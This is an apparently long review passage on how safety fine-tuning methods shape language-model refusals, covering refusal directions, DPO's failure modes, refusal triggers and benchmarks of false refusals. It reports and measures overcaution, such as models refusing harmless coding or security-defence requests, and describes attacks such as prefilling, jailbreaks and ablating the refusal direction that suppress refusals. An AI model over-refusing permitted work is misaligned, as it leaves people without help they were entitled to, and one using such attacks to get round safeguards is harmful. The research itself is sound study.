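Nguyen and colleagues describe their comparison as varying only the training objective, which isn't quite right for either contrast they draw.

SFT and Ra-SFT have the same objective, minimising the imitation loss, but the model imitates different text in each. Any difference between their results is therefore an effect of the data. For Qwen, the researchers also switched on the model's built-in thinking mode for Ra-SFT and switched it off for the other two methods.

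ORPO differed from SFT in its training data as well as its objective. It needs a rejected response for every prompt, which the SFT data lacked, so the researchers matched the 4,000 BeaverTails prompts against the original dataset to build a new set of 11,179 examples. It apparently included none of Alpaca's harmless instructions. Over three passes through the data, the ORPO models trained on about 33,500 safety examples and the SFT models on 12,000. Either the extra safety examples or the rejected responses, which showed the models what not to write, could account for some of ORPO's stronger refusals.

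The share of ordinary data can matter as much as the choice of method. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) trained a small Brazilian-Portuguese model by SFT with a fixed set of refusals and varied only the share of general instructions. False refusals fell from 32.4% when general data made up a tenth of the mix to 5.9% when it made up half. These figures are rough because there were only 34 test prompts, but they suggest that ORPO, trained without Alpaca, should have produced more false refusals than SFT. Instead, it produced clearly fewer on Llama and Qwen. The lack of Alpaca data therefore can't explain ORPO's advantage, but the content of the chosen responses might, since some may be helpful answers to alarming but harmless questions.

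It would be easy to run a cleaner test by training two models with ORPO on the same 11,179 examples, one with the preference weight $\lambda = 0$ and the other with $\lambda = 0.1$. ORPO with $\lambda = 0$ is plain SFT on the chosen responses, so comparing the two models would isolate the effect of the preference term.

The comparison also leaves out RLHF and every other form of online reinforcement learning, since those methods generate their own training data.

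### Refusal as a direction

The researchers also wanted to know whether the three methods produce refusal in the same way inside the model. They relied on a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. At each layer of a model, the activation for a prompt is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Take the average point for prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average point for prompts that it answers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes this difference separately for each layer. For layer $\ell$ it is

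$$r_\ell = \bar{a}_\ell(\text{refused}) - \bar{a}_\ell(\text{answered}),$$

where $\bar{a}_\ell$ is the average activation at that layer over the prompts in each group.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) on refused prompts and (1, 1) on answered ones. The refusal direction would be (2, 0), so removing or adding it changes only the first number. Removing it from an activation of (2.5, 4) leaves (0, 4), and adding it gives (4.5, 4).

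Arditi and colleagues tested both removing and adding the refusal direction in real chat models. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but refused far fewer after the researchers removed the direction at every layer and every token. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. The direction is therefore a cause of refusal and not just a sign of it, and the models must still have had the knowledge needed to comply, since removing the direction was enough to make them do so more often.

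*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusing requests that were underspecified or beyond the model's ability. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusals and false refusals. *Minionese* (2026) summarises other studies that found that a cone of directions could control refusal and that models represented harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. A jailbreak can therefore suppress a refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

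Nguyen and colleagues computed refusal directions from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. All three kinds of training moved the direction away from the base model's, and the resulting directions differed from one another. In each of the three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction. In Gemma's later layers, for example, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions was still 0.72 to 0.8. In Llama and Qwen, the strength of the direction peaked in the middle-to-late layers after SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after Ra-SFT.

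Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training objective shapes how a model represents refusal. But if you compare the objectives, their results seem to me better evidence about the training text than about the objective.

The SFT direction is close to the ORPO direction and far from the Ra-SFT direction, even though SFT uses the same loss and prompts as Ra-SFT and ORPO uses different ones. SFT and ORPO do both use responses that contain no reasoning.

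### Which components carry refusal

To find the parts of a model that cause refusal, the researchers used activation patching, which Du and colleagues also used to locate stored facts. Here they copied activations from a harmless prompt into the run on a matching harmful one and measured how far the model moved from refusing towards complying. A score of 1 means the swap alone produced the harmless-prompt behaviour, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative score means the part had been suppressing refusal. They first patched whole layers, then the components within each layer: attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token's activation separately.

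The late layers mattered most under all three methods, but the important components varied.

- In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect after SFT, and it worked against refusal (−0.33). Its effect was weaker after Ra-SFT (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15). After Ra-SFT a single MLP in layer 31 scored +0.90, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs.
- In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread the effect almost evenly, with scores between +0.24 and +0.47 for every component tested. Ra-SFT relied on a few MLPs, some of which promoted refusal and some of which opposed it.
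- In Qwen, MLPs dominated under every method.

The base model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the training. Some of the rankings are also unstable. Resampling the prompts produced rankings of Gemma's components that correlated with the originals at only 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO. Two runs of the same Gemma ORPO model gave different refusal results for 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

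Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model's internal structure explains which attacks work on it. In their view, the SFT models are vulnerable to role-play and similar framings because these models rely on attention heads, which are sensitive to wording. This explanation fits Llama but not Gemma, where SFT and ORPO produced the same even spread but the StrongREJECT attack success rate was 31.0% for SFT and 0.0% for ORPO.

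The steering experiments are more informative about over-generalization. Subtracting the refusal direction from the Gemma ORPO model's activations cut its false refusals from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success on a sample of WildJailbreak rose only from 3.2% to 4.0% and its MMLU score stayed at 45%. So about a third of this model's false refusals could be removed with little loss of protection. In Qwen's SFT model, the same adjustment cut false refusals from 63.6% to 44.0% but raised attack success from 31.2% to 39.6%. Steering towards refusal ruined the general ability of Llama's SFT and ORPO models, whose MMLU scores fell to zero.

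### SFT, DPO and unlearning on synthetic data

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained a small transformer on artificial strings to gain more control over the data. Each string combines tasks, which stand for verbs such as "design", with the material they apply to, which stands for nouns such as "bicycle" or "bomb". Neither part is unsafe alone, since designing a bicycle and describing the history of bombs are both harmless. The model had to learn which combinations were unsafe and respond to those with a single "null" token, the equivalent of a refusal.

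They compared SFT and DPO with a form of unlearning, which here means imitating the preferred response while also lowering the probability of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \ell(x, y_w) - \gamma\, \ell(x, y_l),$$

where $\ell$ is the imitation loss and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second term. All three methods drew on the same safety dataset, though SFT ignored the rejected responses.

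All three objectives changed the model in a similar way. Let $\Delta W$ be the weights of an MLP layer after safety training minus its weights before. The product of $\Delta W$ and the activations was close to zero for safe inputs but much larger for unsafe ones. In effect, the training had added a small detector for unsafe inputs. This separated the activations for safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters, which lay further apart after DPO and unlearning than after SFT. Jailbreaks were also harder to construct against the DPO and unlearning models than against the SFT model.

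Part of the difference between the methods may be how strongly they change the model. Jain and colleagues took the SFT model and moved its weights further along $\Delta W$ than training had. The model became more robust to jailbreaks and did as well as before on safe inputs, so SFT had evidently changed the weights in a useful direction but not far enough. For DPO, a higher learning rate also widened the gap between the clusters.

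Even the stronger methods could be jailbroken. Attacks that blended safe and unsafe material succeeded 97.2% of the time against a DPO model trained at the higher learning rate. Successful jailbreaks produced activations much like those of safe inputs, so they did not trigger the detector.

The researchers found similar clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. This supports their description of what safety training does, but not their ranking of the methods, because they compared each chat model only with its own pre-trained version. A one-token refusal also leaves out much of what makes real refusals difficult, because the model can't word it badly or get later tokens wrong.

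### How DPO can lower its loss without teaching refusal

With real text, DPO has sometimes done much worse. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, explain why by working out how hard each training step pushes. They treat a response as a single token. In the notation used earlier, where $h_\theta(y)$ is the logarithm of how many times more probable a response has become since training began, a DPO step raises the model's raw score for *refuse* and lowers its score for *comply* in proportion to

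$$w = \sigma\Big(-\beta\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta C}}.$$

Here $C$ is how much the gap between the two raw scores has widened. At the start, $C = 0$ and $w = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Zhao and colleagues used, $w$ falls to 0.12 when $C$ reaches 4 and below 0.01 when it reaches 10. The push therefore weakens as the gap grows, even if *refuse* is still very improbable.

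In the earlier example, where both responses sank to a probability of 0.05, $w$ has already fallen to 0.14 with $\beta = 1$. Under SFT, the corresponding push on *refuse* is one minus its probability, or 0.95, and it stays high until the model actually refuses.

A step that changed only these two scores could not make *refuse* less probable. But all responses depend on the same weights, so a step can also raise the scores of unrelated text, and DPO has no term to prevent this. Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this problem. When they wrote the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue, their DPO model gave the refusals in its training data a lower probability than the original model did.

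Starting the answer for the model in this way is called a prefilling attack, and it works because refusal training tends to affect mainly the first few tokens. On Llama-3-8B it succeeded 54.7% of the time before safety training, 21.0% after DPO and 7.1% after SFT. The SFT data included examples in which a harmful answer had already begun, so the model had trained on cases similar to this attack. Two other attacks succeeded about equally often after DPO and SFT: conversations that led up to a harmful request over several turns (52.1% and 51.1%) and prompts that ended with an optimised string of characters (13.3% and 14.3%). The analysis therefore identifies a real weakness in DPO, but in these tests it mattered mainly for prefilling attacks.

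Zhao and colleagues trained the model to imitate refusals directly and added a separate term that makes harmful responses less likely. The push towards refusal no longer depended on the gap between the refusal and the harmful response. This reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks to 5.5%.

Menezes and colleagues report a more puzzling failure with DPO, which they tried three times on their Portuguese model of 1.7 billion weights. The first attempt used pairs from an existing dataset and over-optimized the model without making it safer. The second paired good refusals with harmful answers that the model itself had written. By the end of that training, the model ranked almost every pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The third attempt used about 28,400 pairs from other researchers and did not make the model safer either.

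DPO's margin is $\beta\,(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l))$, and its accuracy is the share of pairs with a margin above zero. Both depend on how far the probabilities of the two responses have moved since training began. Neither measures which response is more likely now, so neither shows what the model will write. If *refuse* rises from 0.001 to 0.01 while *comply* falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the pair counts as correct, but the model still complies.

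Something like this seems to have happened in training, where the log shows an average reward of +0.85 for the refusals. If the reward has its usual definition, $\beta\, h_\theta(y_w)$, then with $\beta = 0.1$ a typical refusal had become about $e^{8.5}$, or roughly 5,000, times more probable. The refusals therefore gained probability, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues observed. But a 40-token refusal needs a gain of only about 24% per token to become 5,000 times more probable, and that may not be enough to change the first word. Menezes and colleagues also point to the first token as the one that determines what the model does.

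The DPO training was also brief, at 153 steps with a low learning rate, so the result does not rule out DPO for this model. SFT on refusals worked, and the final version refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

A study of Hausa, a West African language, shows how a DPO result can look better than it is. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 translated examples that people had corrected, and trained a second version with 7,000 uncorrected examples added. They then applied DPO to each SFT model. A judge model, Gemini, rated the language of the responses to harmful prompts, and the researchers converted these ratings to a score from 0 to 1.

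| Model | False refusals | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT, corrected data | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| SFT then DPO, corrected data | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| SFT, all data | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| SFT then DPO, all data | 11.0% | 0.04 |

Both DPO models scored close to the original model on every measure, and their sample responses were similar too. Asked how to steal candles from a shop, all three rambled about the shop in broken Hausa. Asked a harmless question about a Hausa dish, all three switched to Chinese. It looks as if DPO undid most of what SFT had taught, or as if the SFT weights were not active when the researchers tested the DPO models. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model how to refuse and DPO taught it when, but either of these problems would reduce false refusals without improving the model's judgement about when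 to refuse.

The refusal rate on harmful prompts could not show this. It was 100% for every model, including the original, because the judge counted any response without harmful content as safe, even if the model could barely write Hausa.

### Refusal outside the training distribution

DPO does not always fail in these ways. It was one of the two strongest methods in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025). The study took a LLaMA-7B model that had been through SFT on ordinary instructions and continued its training on a mixture of ordinary and safety data. It compared DPO and ORPO with PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and with KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. It also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 responses and PPO's reward model picks one, with no further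 training.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled, first on prompts from the same source as the safety training data and then on two other sets. These results use low-temperature sampling, which makes responses less varied.

| Method | Same source | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no safety data | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best of 16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
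| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |

On familiar prompts, the four trained methods were within about six percentage points of one another. On DataAdvisor, ORPO fulfilled half of the harmful requests, while PPO fulfilled almost none. No method falsely refused more than 2.2% of the harmless prompts in this setting, but those prompts were ordinary instructions, which are much easier to tell from harmful requests than the harmless prompts in XSTest are.

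ORPO's poor showing may not contradict its success in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, because the two studies compared it with different methods. Nguyen and colleagues found that ORPO refused harmful requests more reliably than SFT, but did not test DPO or PPO. Janiak and colleagues found that it refused them less reliably than DPO and PPO, and their SFT model had no safety training, so their results don't allow a fair comparison between ORPO and SFT. Preference training in general may beat SFT, with ORPO one of its weaker forms. Janiak and colleagues suspect that ORPO's imitation term limits how well it generalizes, but they did not vary the term's weight to test this, and they also gave ORPO a learning rate eight times that of DPO.

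Comparing best-of-16 with PPO is more informative, because both used the same reward model. Best-of-16, which chose among the SFT model's responses, barely helped, presumably because few of those responses were refusals. At a higher temperature, where the 16 responses differed more, the share of DataAdvisor requests fulfilled fell from 88.1% to 73.9%. PPO used the reward model's scores to train the model, and the share fell to 0.4%. But when the researchers let PPO move the model further from its starting point, false refusals rose steeply.

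## False refusals and the make-up of safety data

Menezes and colleagues reduced false refusals by adding ordinary instructions to the training data, without changing the training method. Several other studies have also kept the method fixed and changed only the examples, which makes it easier to see how much over-generalization comes from the data.

### From a hundred safety examples to two thousand

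In 2023, many open models had been trained to follow instructions on datasets with almost no refusals. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) read 50 responses that one such model, LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, gave to malicious instructions, and judged 44 of them unsafe. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite 2,000 hostile questions from an Anthropic dataset as instructions and write safe responses, most of which were refusals. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained a model on each mixture.

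Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, about 2% to 5% of the training data. General ability hardly changed. Even with 2,000 safety examples, the score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell only from 77.2% to 77.1%.

False refusals rose with the number of safety examples. The model trained on 2,000 of them gave over-cautious responses to more than half of the harmless XSTest prompts, though the test had only 50 prompts and a margin of error of about 14 points. All the models were trained by SFT on the same ordinary instructions, so the increase must have come from the safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

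The wording of the examples also affected how well refusal generalized. Models trained on hostile questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied more often with harmful instructions than models trained on the same requests worded as instructions. The question-trained models had apparently learned to refuse based partly on phrasing, not only on content.

### Harmless wording as a cue for refusal

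*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for false refusals. Most of the wording in a harmful prompt is harmless. One example prompt asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, so "can you help me" and "create a video" can become cues for refusal too. The paper calls these cues refusal triggers.

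The word "kill" shows how this could work. Their training loss has one term for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(x, \textit{refuse}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(x, \textit{comply}),$$

where $\ell$ is the imitation loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the harmful prompts. Suppose "kill" appears in $n_h$ harmful prompts and $n_b$ harmless ones, and the model has nothing but this word to go on. The loss is then lowest when the model refuses with probability

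$$p = \frac{\alpha\, n_h}{\alpha\, n_h + (1-\alpha)\, n_b}.$$

If no harmless prompt contains "kill", $p$ is 1, however many other harmless examples there are, and the model would refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and 40 harmful prompts, 10 harmless prompts containing "kill" bring $p$ down to 0.5, and 40 bring it down to 0.2. These figures are only an illustration, because a real model uses the whole prompt. But once "kill" alone no longer determines whether the training response is a refusal, the model can lower its loss further only by using the other words, such as "Python process".

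To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training prompt and keep everything else. A request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for ways to open it and retrieve them legally. Before safety training, an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, modified to refuse less, refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After SFT that included harmless data, it refused 71.4%. When GPT-4o rewrote the prompts to resemble the originals less closely, the figure fell to 45.4%, as expected if the leftover wording was causing refusals.

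The remedy is to train the model to answer the harmless versions. Xue and colleagues used 248 such examples instead of about 22,000 examples from Alpaca. They tried this with SFT and with reinforcement learning, where the reward was based on a rule-based check for harmful responses. The table gives results for the uncensored Llama 3 model. Koala contains ordinary user requests, OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless prompts that strong models tend to refuse, and SORRY-Bench contains unsafe requests.

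| Training | Refusals, Koala | Refusals, GSM8K | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Attack success, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5.0% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| SFT, Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| SFT, matched examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| RL, Alpaca | 6.7% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| RL, matched examples | 4.4% | 0.0% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

Changing the harmless data made a difference of about 40 percentage points on OR-Bench-Hard, compared with about two for changing the training method. The method mattered much more on GSM8K, where the SFT model refused almost every grade-school maths problem and the RL model, trained with the same Alpaca data, refused none. In this experiment, the data largely determined how the model treated prompts close to the harmful ones, and the method affected whether refusal spread to unrelated subjects. Refusal may have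 spread less with RL because the training included a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

The SFT model trained with Alpaca is a suspiciously weak baseline, though. Bianchi and colleagues also combined safety examples with about 20,000 Alpaca instructions and saw no comparable collapse. If Xue and colleagues' settings were poorly suited to Alpaca, the table exaggerates the benefit of matched examples. Attack success also rose with the matched examples under both methods, reaching 25.3% with reinforcement learning.

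### Training on the reason without the refusal

Safety data consists of prompts and responses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the prompts the same and changed the responses. They took 256 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and split each response into a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that", and a rationale, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal and can result in serious consequences". They fine-tuned four base models on the statements alone, the rationales alone, or both, each time adding the same 1,024 Alpaca examples.

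The table shows each model's false refusal rate on XSTest and the average share of harmful requests it fulfilled on four safety benchmarks, which include jailbreaks. All figures are percentages.

| Model | False refusals: statement | False refusals: both | False refusals: rationale | Harmful: statement | Harmful: both | Harmful: rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 61 | 29 | 25 | 21 | 20 |
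| Mistral-7B | 44 | 51 | 25 | 27 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 | 56 | 32 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69 | 63 | 35 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

Training on rationales without the statement roughly halved false refusals compared with training on both parts, and the models resisted these harmful requests about as well. The pattern held for models with up to 72 billion weights. When a user asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on both parts said it could not provide information that might cause harm, while the one trained only on rationales gave instructions. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained only on rationales still didn't help, and said that doing so was illegal and dangerous.

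The rationale-only models may comply with slightly more direct harmful requests. On one set, MaliciousInstruct, they fulfilled 3% to 6% of requests, compared with 0% to 3% for the other models, though the gap nearly vanished when GPT-5.1 was the judge. The false refusal figures also depend on the judge. Kim and Kim counted evasive or partial answers as refusals, which gave the rationale-only Llama model a rate of 29%. Human raters put it at 26%, and a more lenient automatic judge put it at 19%.

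General ability stayed about the same, and average scores on six benchmarks differed by no more than 2.3 points between versions of a model. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more. For example, Qwen scored 69.2% on GSM8K after training on rationales and 76.1% after training on both parts, while Gemma did better with rationales alone.

Rationales cut to one sentence, about as long as a refusal statement, worked just as well as full ones, so length doesn't explain their benefit. Opening with the same words each time seems to matter more. When Kim and Kim began every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to refusing, the Llama model's false refusals rose from 29% to 56%. Moving the refusal statement from the beginning to the end of the response reduced them from 61% to 40%. Using 15 different wordings of the statement reduced them to 45%, but varying the wording made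 no difference in Gemma.

SFT adds up the loss over every token, so when all safety responses begin alike, a model can reduce much of its loss by learning whether to produce that opening. Crude cues such as "kill" are often enough for this. But to begin with "Counterfeiting money is illegal", the model has to work out what the request is about. Rationales that named the requested act led to fewer false refusals than vague ones about "this kind of behavior" (20% versus 34% for Llama), though models trained on the specific rationales also fulfilled a slightly larger share of harmful requests.

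In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to responses whose prompts contained one chosen word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". They tested the models on 50 harmless prompts for each word. Compared with training on rationales alone, compliance on the chosen word fell in all 20 combinations of model and word. For "steal", Mistral's compliance dropped from 68% to 40%. Some of the effect extended to other words, as Llama complied less with prompts about money whichever word the researchers chose.

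These results also affect how to interpret Bianchi and colleagues' finding about the amount of safety data. Kim and Kim increased the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048. Llama's false refusals rose from 52% to 84% when it was trained on statements alone. With rationales alone, they stayed between 25% and 30%, while the share of MaliciousInstruct requests it fulfilled fell from 6% to zero. For Gemma and Qwen, false refusals rose with more rationales, to 40% and 46%, but stayed lower than with statements alone or both parts. Much of the harm from too much safety data therefore seems to come from repeating a stock refusal.

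### The cost to security defenders

Some people's work requires them to ask questions that look dangerous. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These models date from 2024, and the figures include evasive replies and generic advice as well as outright refusals.

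The models refused most often when the work involved thinking like an attacker. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and none of those about reading logs. They also refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. The two groups of prompts differed in other ways too, so the words may not account for the whole gap.

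Stating that the work was authorized made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), but 11.6% of prompts without them. When the researchers removed these phrases and kept the tasks the same, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers often make them too, but the study did not examine the models' training data.

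The models were probably reacting to more than forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A classifier that used only the presence of attack-related words or a claim of authorization ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. One that used a numerical representation of the prompt's overall meaning did so 83% of the time. This fits Xue and colleagues' finding that models refuse harmless prompts more often when their internal representations are close to those of refusal triggers.

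### False refusals in current models

Leading commercial models refuse few harmless requests in their developers' own tests. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, Anthropic measured false refusal rates of 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1, all 2025 models. Among its 2026 models, Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and places Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest rates.

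A low average false-refusal rate can hide a high rate for one group. If one test prompt in a hundred came from security defenders and a model refused 20% of those and nothing else, its overall rate would be 0.2%. Opus 4.5's false refusals clustered in a few subjects, including cybersecurity and chemical weapons.

The trade-off also persists in some newer models. Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refuses more harmless ones. Mythos 5.1, by contrast, rarely refuses harmless requests about sensitive topics, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it gives undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), however, reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6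 and is also less likely to refuse harmless ones.

Independent tests of Fable 5 found far more blocked requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that another model answered about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, most of them science questions. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These results probably reflect Fable 5's separate filters much more than its trained refusals.

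### When is a false refusal worth its cost?

A developer might reply that false refusals are an acceptable price for preventing serious harm. Suppose a request has probability $p$ of coming from someone who will misuse the answer. Let $H$ be the cost of helping that person and $B$ the benefit of helping anyone else. Refusing is better when $pH > (1-p)B$, or

$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If helping a malicious user does 99 times as much harm as helping an honest user does good, the model should refuse whenever the chance of misuse is above 1%. Near that threshold, about 99 of every 100 people it refuses are honest. Anthropic uses a similar argument for Fable 5.1's filters, which have a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks.

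This argument can justify refusing ambiguous requests, but not the false refusals that XSTest measures, since refusing to explain how to kill a Python process makes nobody safer. It also assumes that the model's judgement is fixed, but better training data might let the model refuse fewer honest users without helping more malicious ones.

Released models already differ in how often they refuse safe prompts and fulfill harmful ones. Kim and Kim found that Mistral's official chat model falsely refused only 4% of XSTest prompts but fulfilled 78% of MaliciousInstruct requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each fulfilled 4% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, but Llama falsely refused 15% of XSTest prompts and Gemma 24%. Gemma did only slightly better than Llama on another set of harmful requests, so its extra false refusals came with little added protection.

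Training on contrasting harmless examples can reduce false refusals without raising the attack success rate, at least for some kinds of prompt. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, SFT with matched examples and reinforcement learning with Alpaca had almost the same attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, about 8%. The SFT model refused 59.2% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, while the reinforcement learning model refused 98.5%. On ordinary Koala requests, however, the SFT model refused more often, at 21.1% compared with 6.7%, so which model has the better trade-off depends on what its users ask.

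The examples also have to be close to the harmful prompts. When Xue and colleagues replaced their examples with the loosest rewrites, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 60.3%, while attack success fell only from 8.0% to 4.2%. Alpaca did better than the loosest rewrites on both measures.

Security work is harder because a defender and an attacker may send the same words, in which case a model trained to answer the defender will also answer the attacker. A developer can instead verify who the user is, as Anthropic does when it relaxes Mythos 5.1's filters for vetted organizations, or train the model to give a partial answer that is useful but safe to give to either.

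## OpenAI's reasoned refusals and safe completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers of this kind, using a method that builds on two others the company published in 2024. One rewards a model for following small, specific rules about its responses, and the other teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it answers.

### Rewards built from small rules

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted to rely less on human safety labels, because labellers without precise instructions fall back on their own judgement. For example, some preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

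The researchers first decided how the model should respond to each kind of request. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who wants to die should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings but provides no methods. The model should comply if a user asks it to classify a hateful sentence.

They then broke these policies into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each one is true. The total reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

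$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y),$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The sum has 18 to 23 terms, depending on the kind of response required, and some of them combine several propositions.

To set the weights $w_i$, a model wrote four responses of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these might be an ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one that complies. The weights minimise the average, over pairs of a better response $y_a$ and a worse one $y_b$, of

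$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big).$$

Suppose the helpfulness model scores working malware at 3 and a polite refusal at 1, so the loss is 3. If the rules add 1.5 for refusing and subtract 1.5 for complying, the refusal scores 2.5 and the malware 1.5, so the loss is zero.

People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. The largest grader judged the propositions correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%. The grader's judgements go directly into the reward during reinforcement learning, whereas Constitutional AI uses the feedback model's judgements to train a preference model.

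### Rules compared with human safety labels

For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained a model on human safety data. Experienced labellers rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7, and the researchers added these ratings to the reward model's training data. They trained a third model without safety data. The table gives percentages for the largest models. Members of the research team judged the responses in the first two columns. The researchers selected 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

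| Training | Unsafe responses | False refusals | Unsafe responses, WildChat | False refusals, XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4 | 1.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 75.9 |
| Human safety data | 0.0 | 15.3 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 75.6 |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 74.4 |

General ability hardly changed. The rule-based model made far fewer false refusals than the one trained on human safety data, but it also gave more unsafe responses. Mu and colleagues combined the two error rates into an F1 score, which was 97.1 for the rule-based model and 91.7 for the human-data model. But the model with no safety data scored 95.8, even though it responded unsafely to almost a third of the WildChat prompts. A developer who cares much more about harmful answers than about false refusals could reasonably prefer the human-data model.

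An earlier version of the human-data model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless training prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model's data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This imbalance caused the refusals even though safety examples made up only 1% of the data. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a low-rated refusal to every harmless prompt, without changing the training objective.

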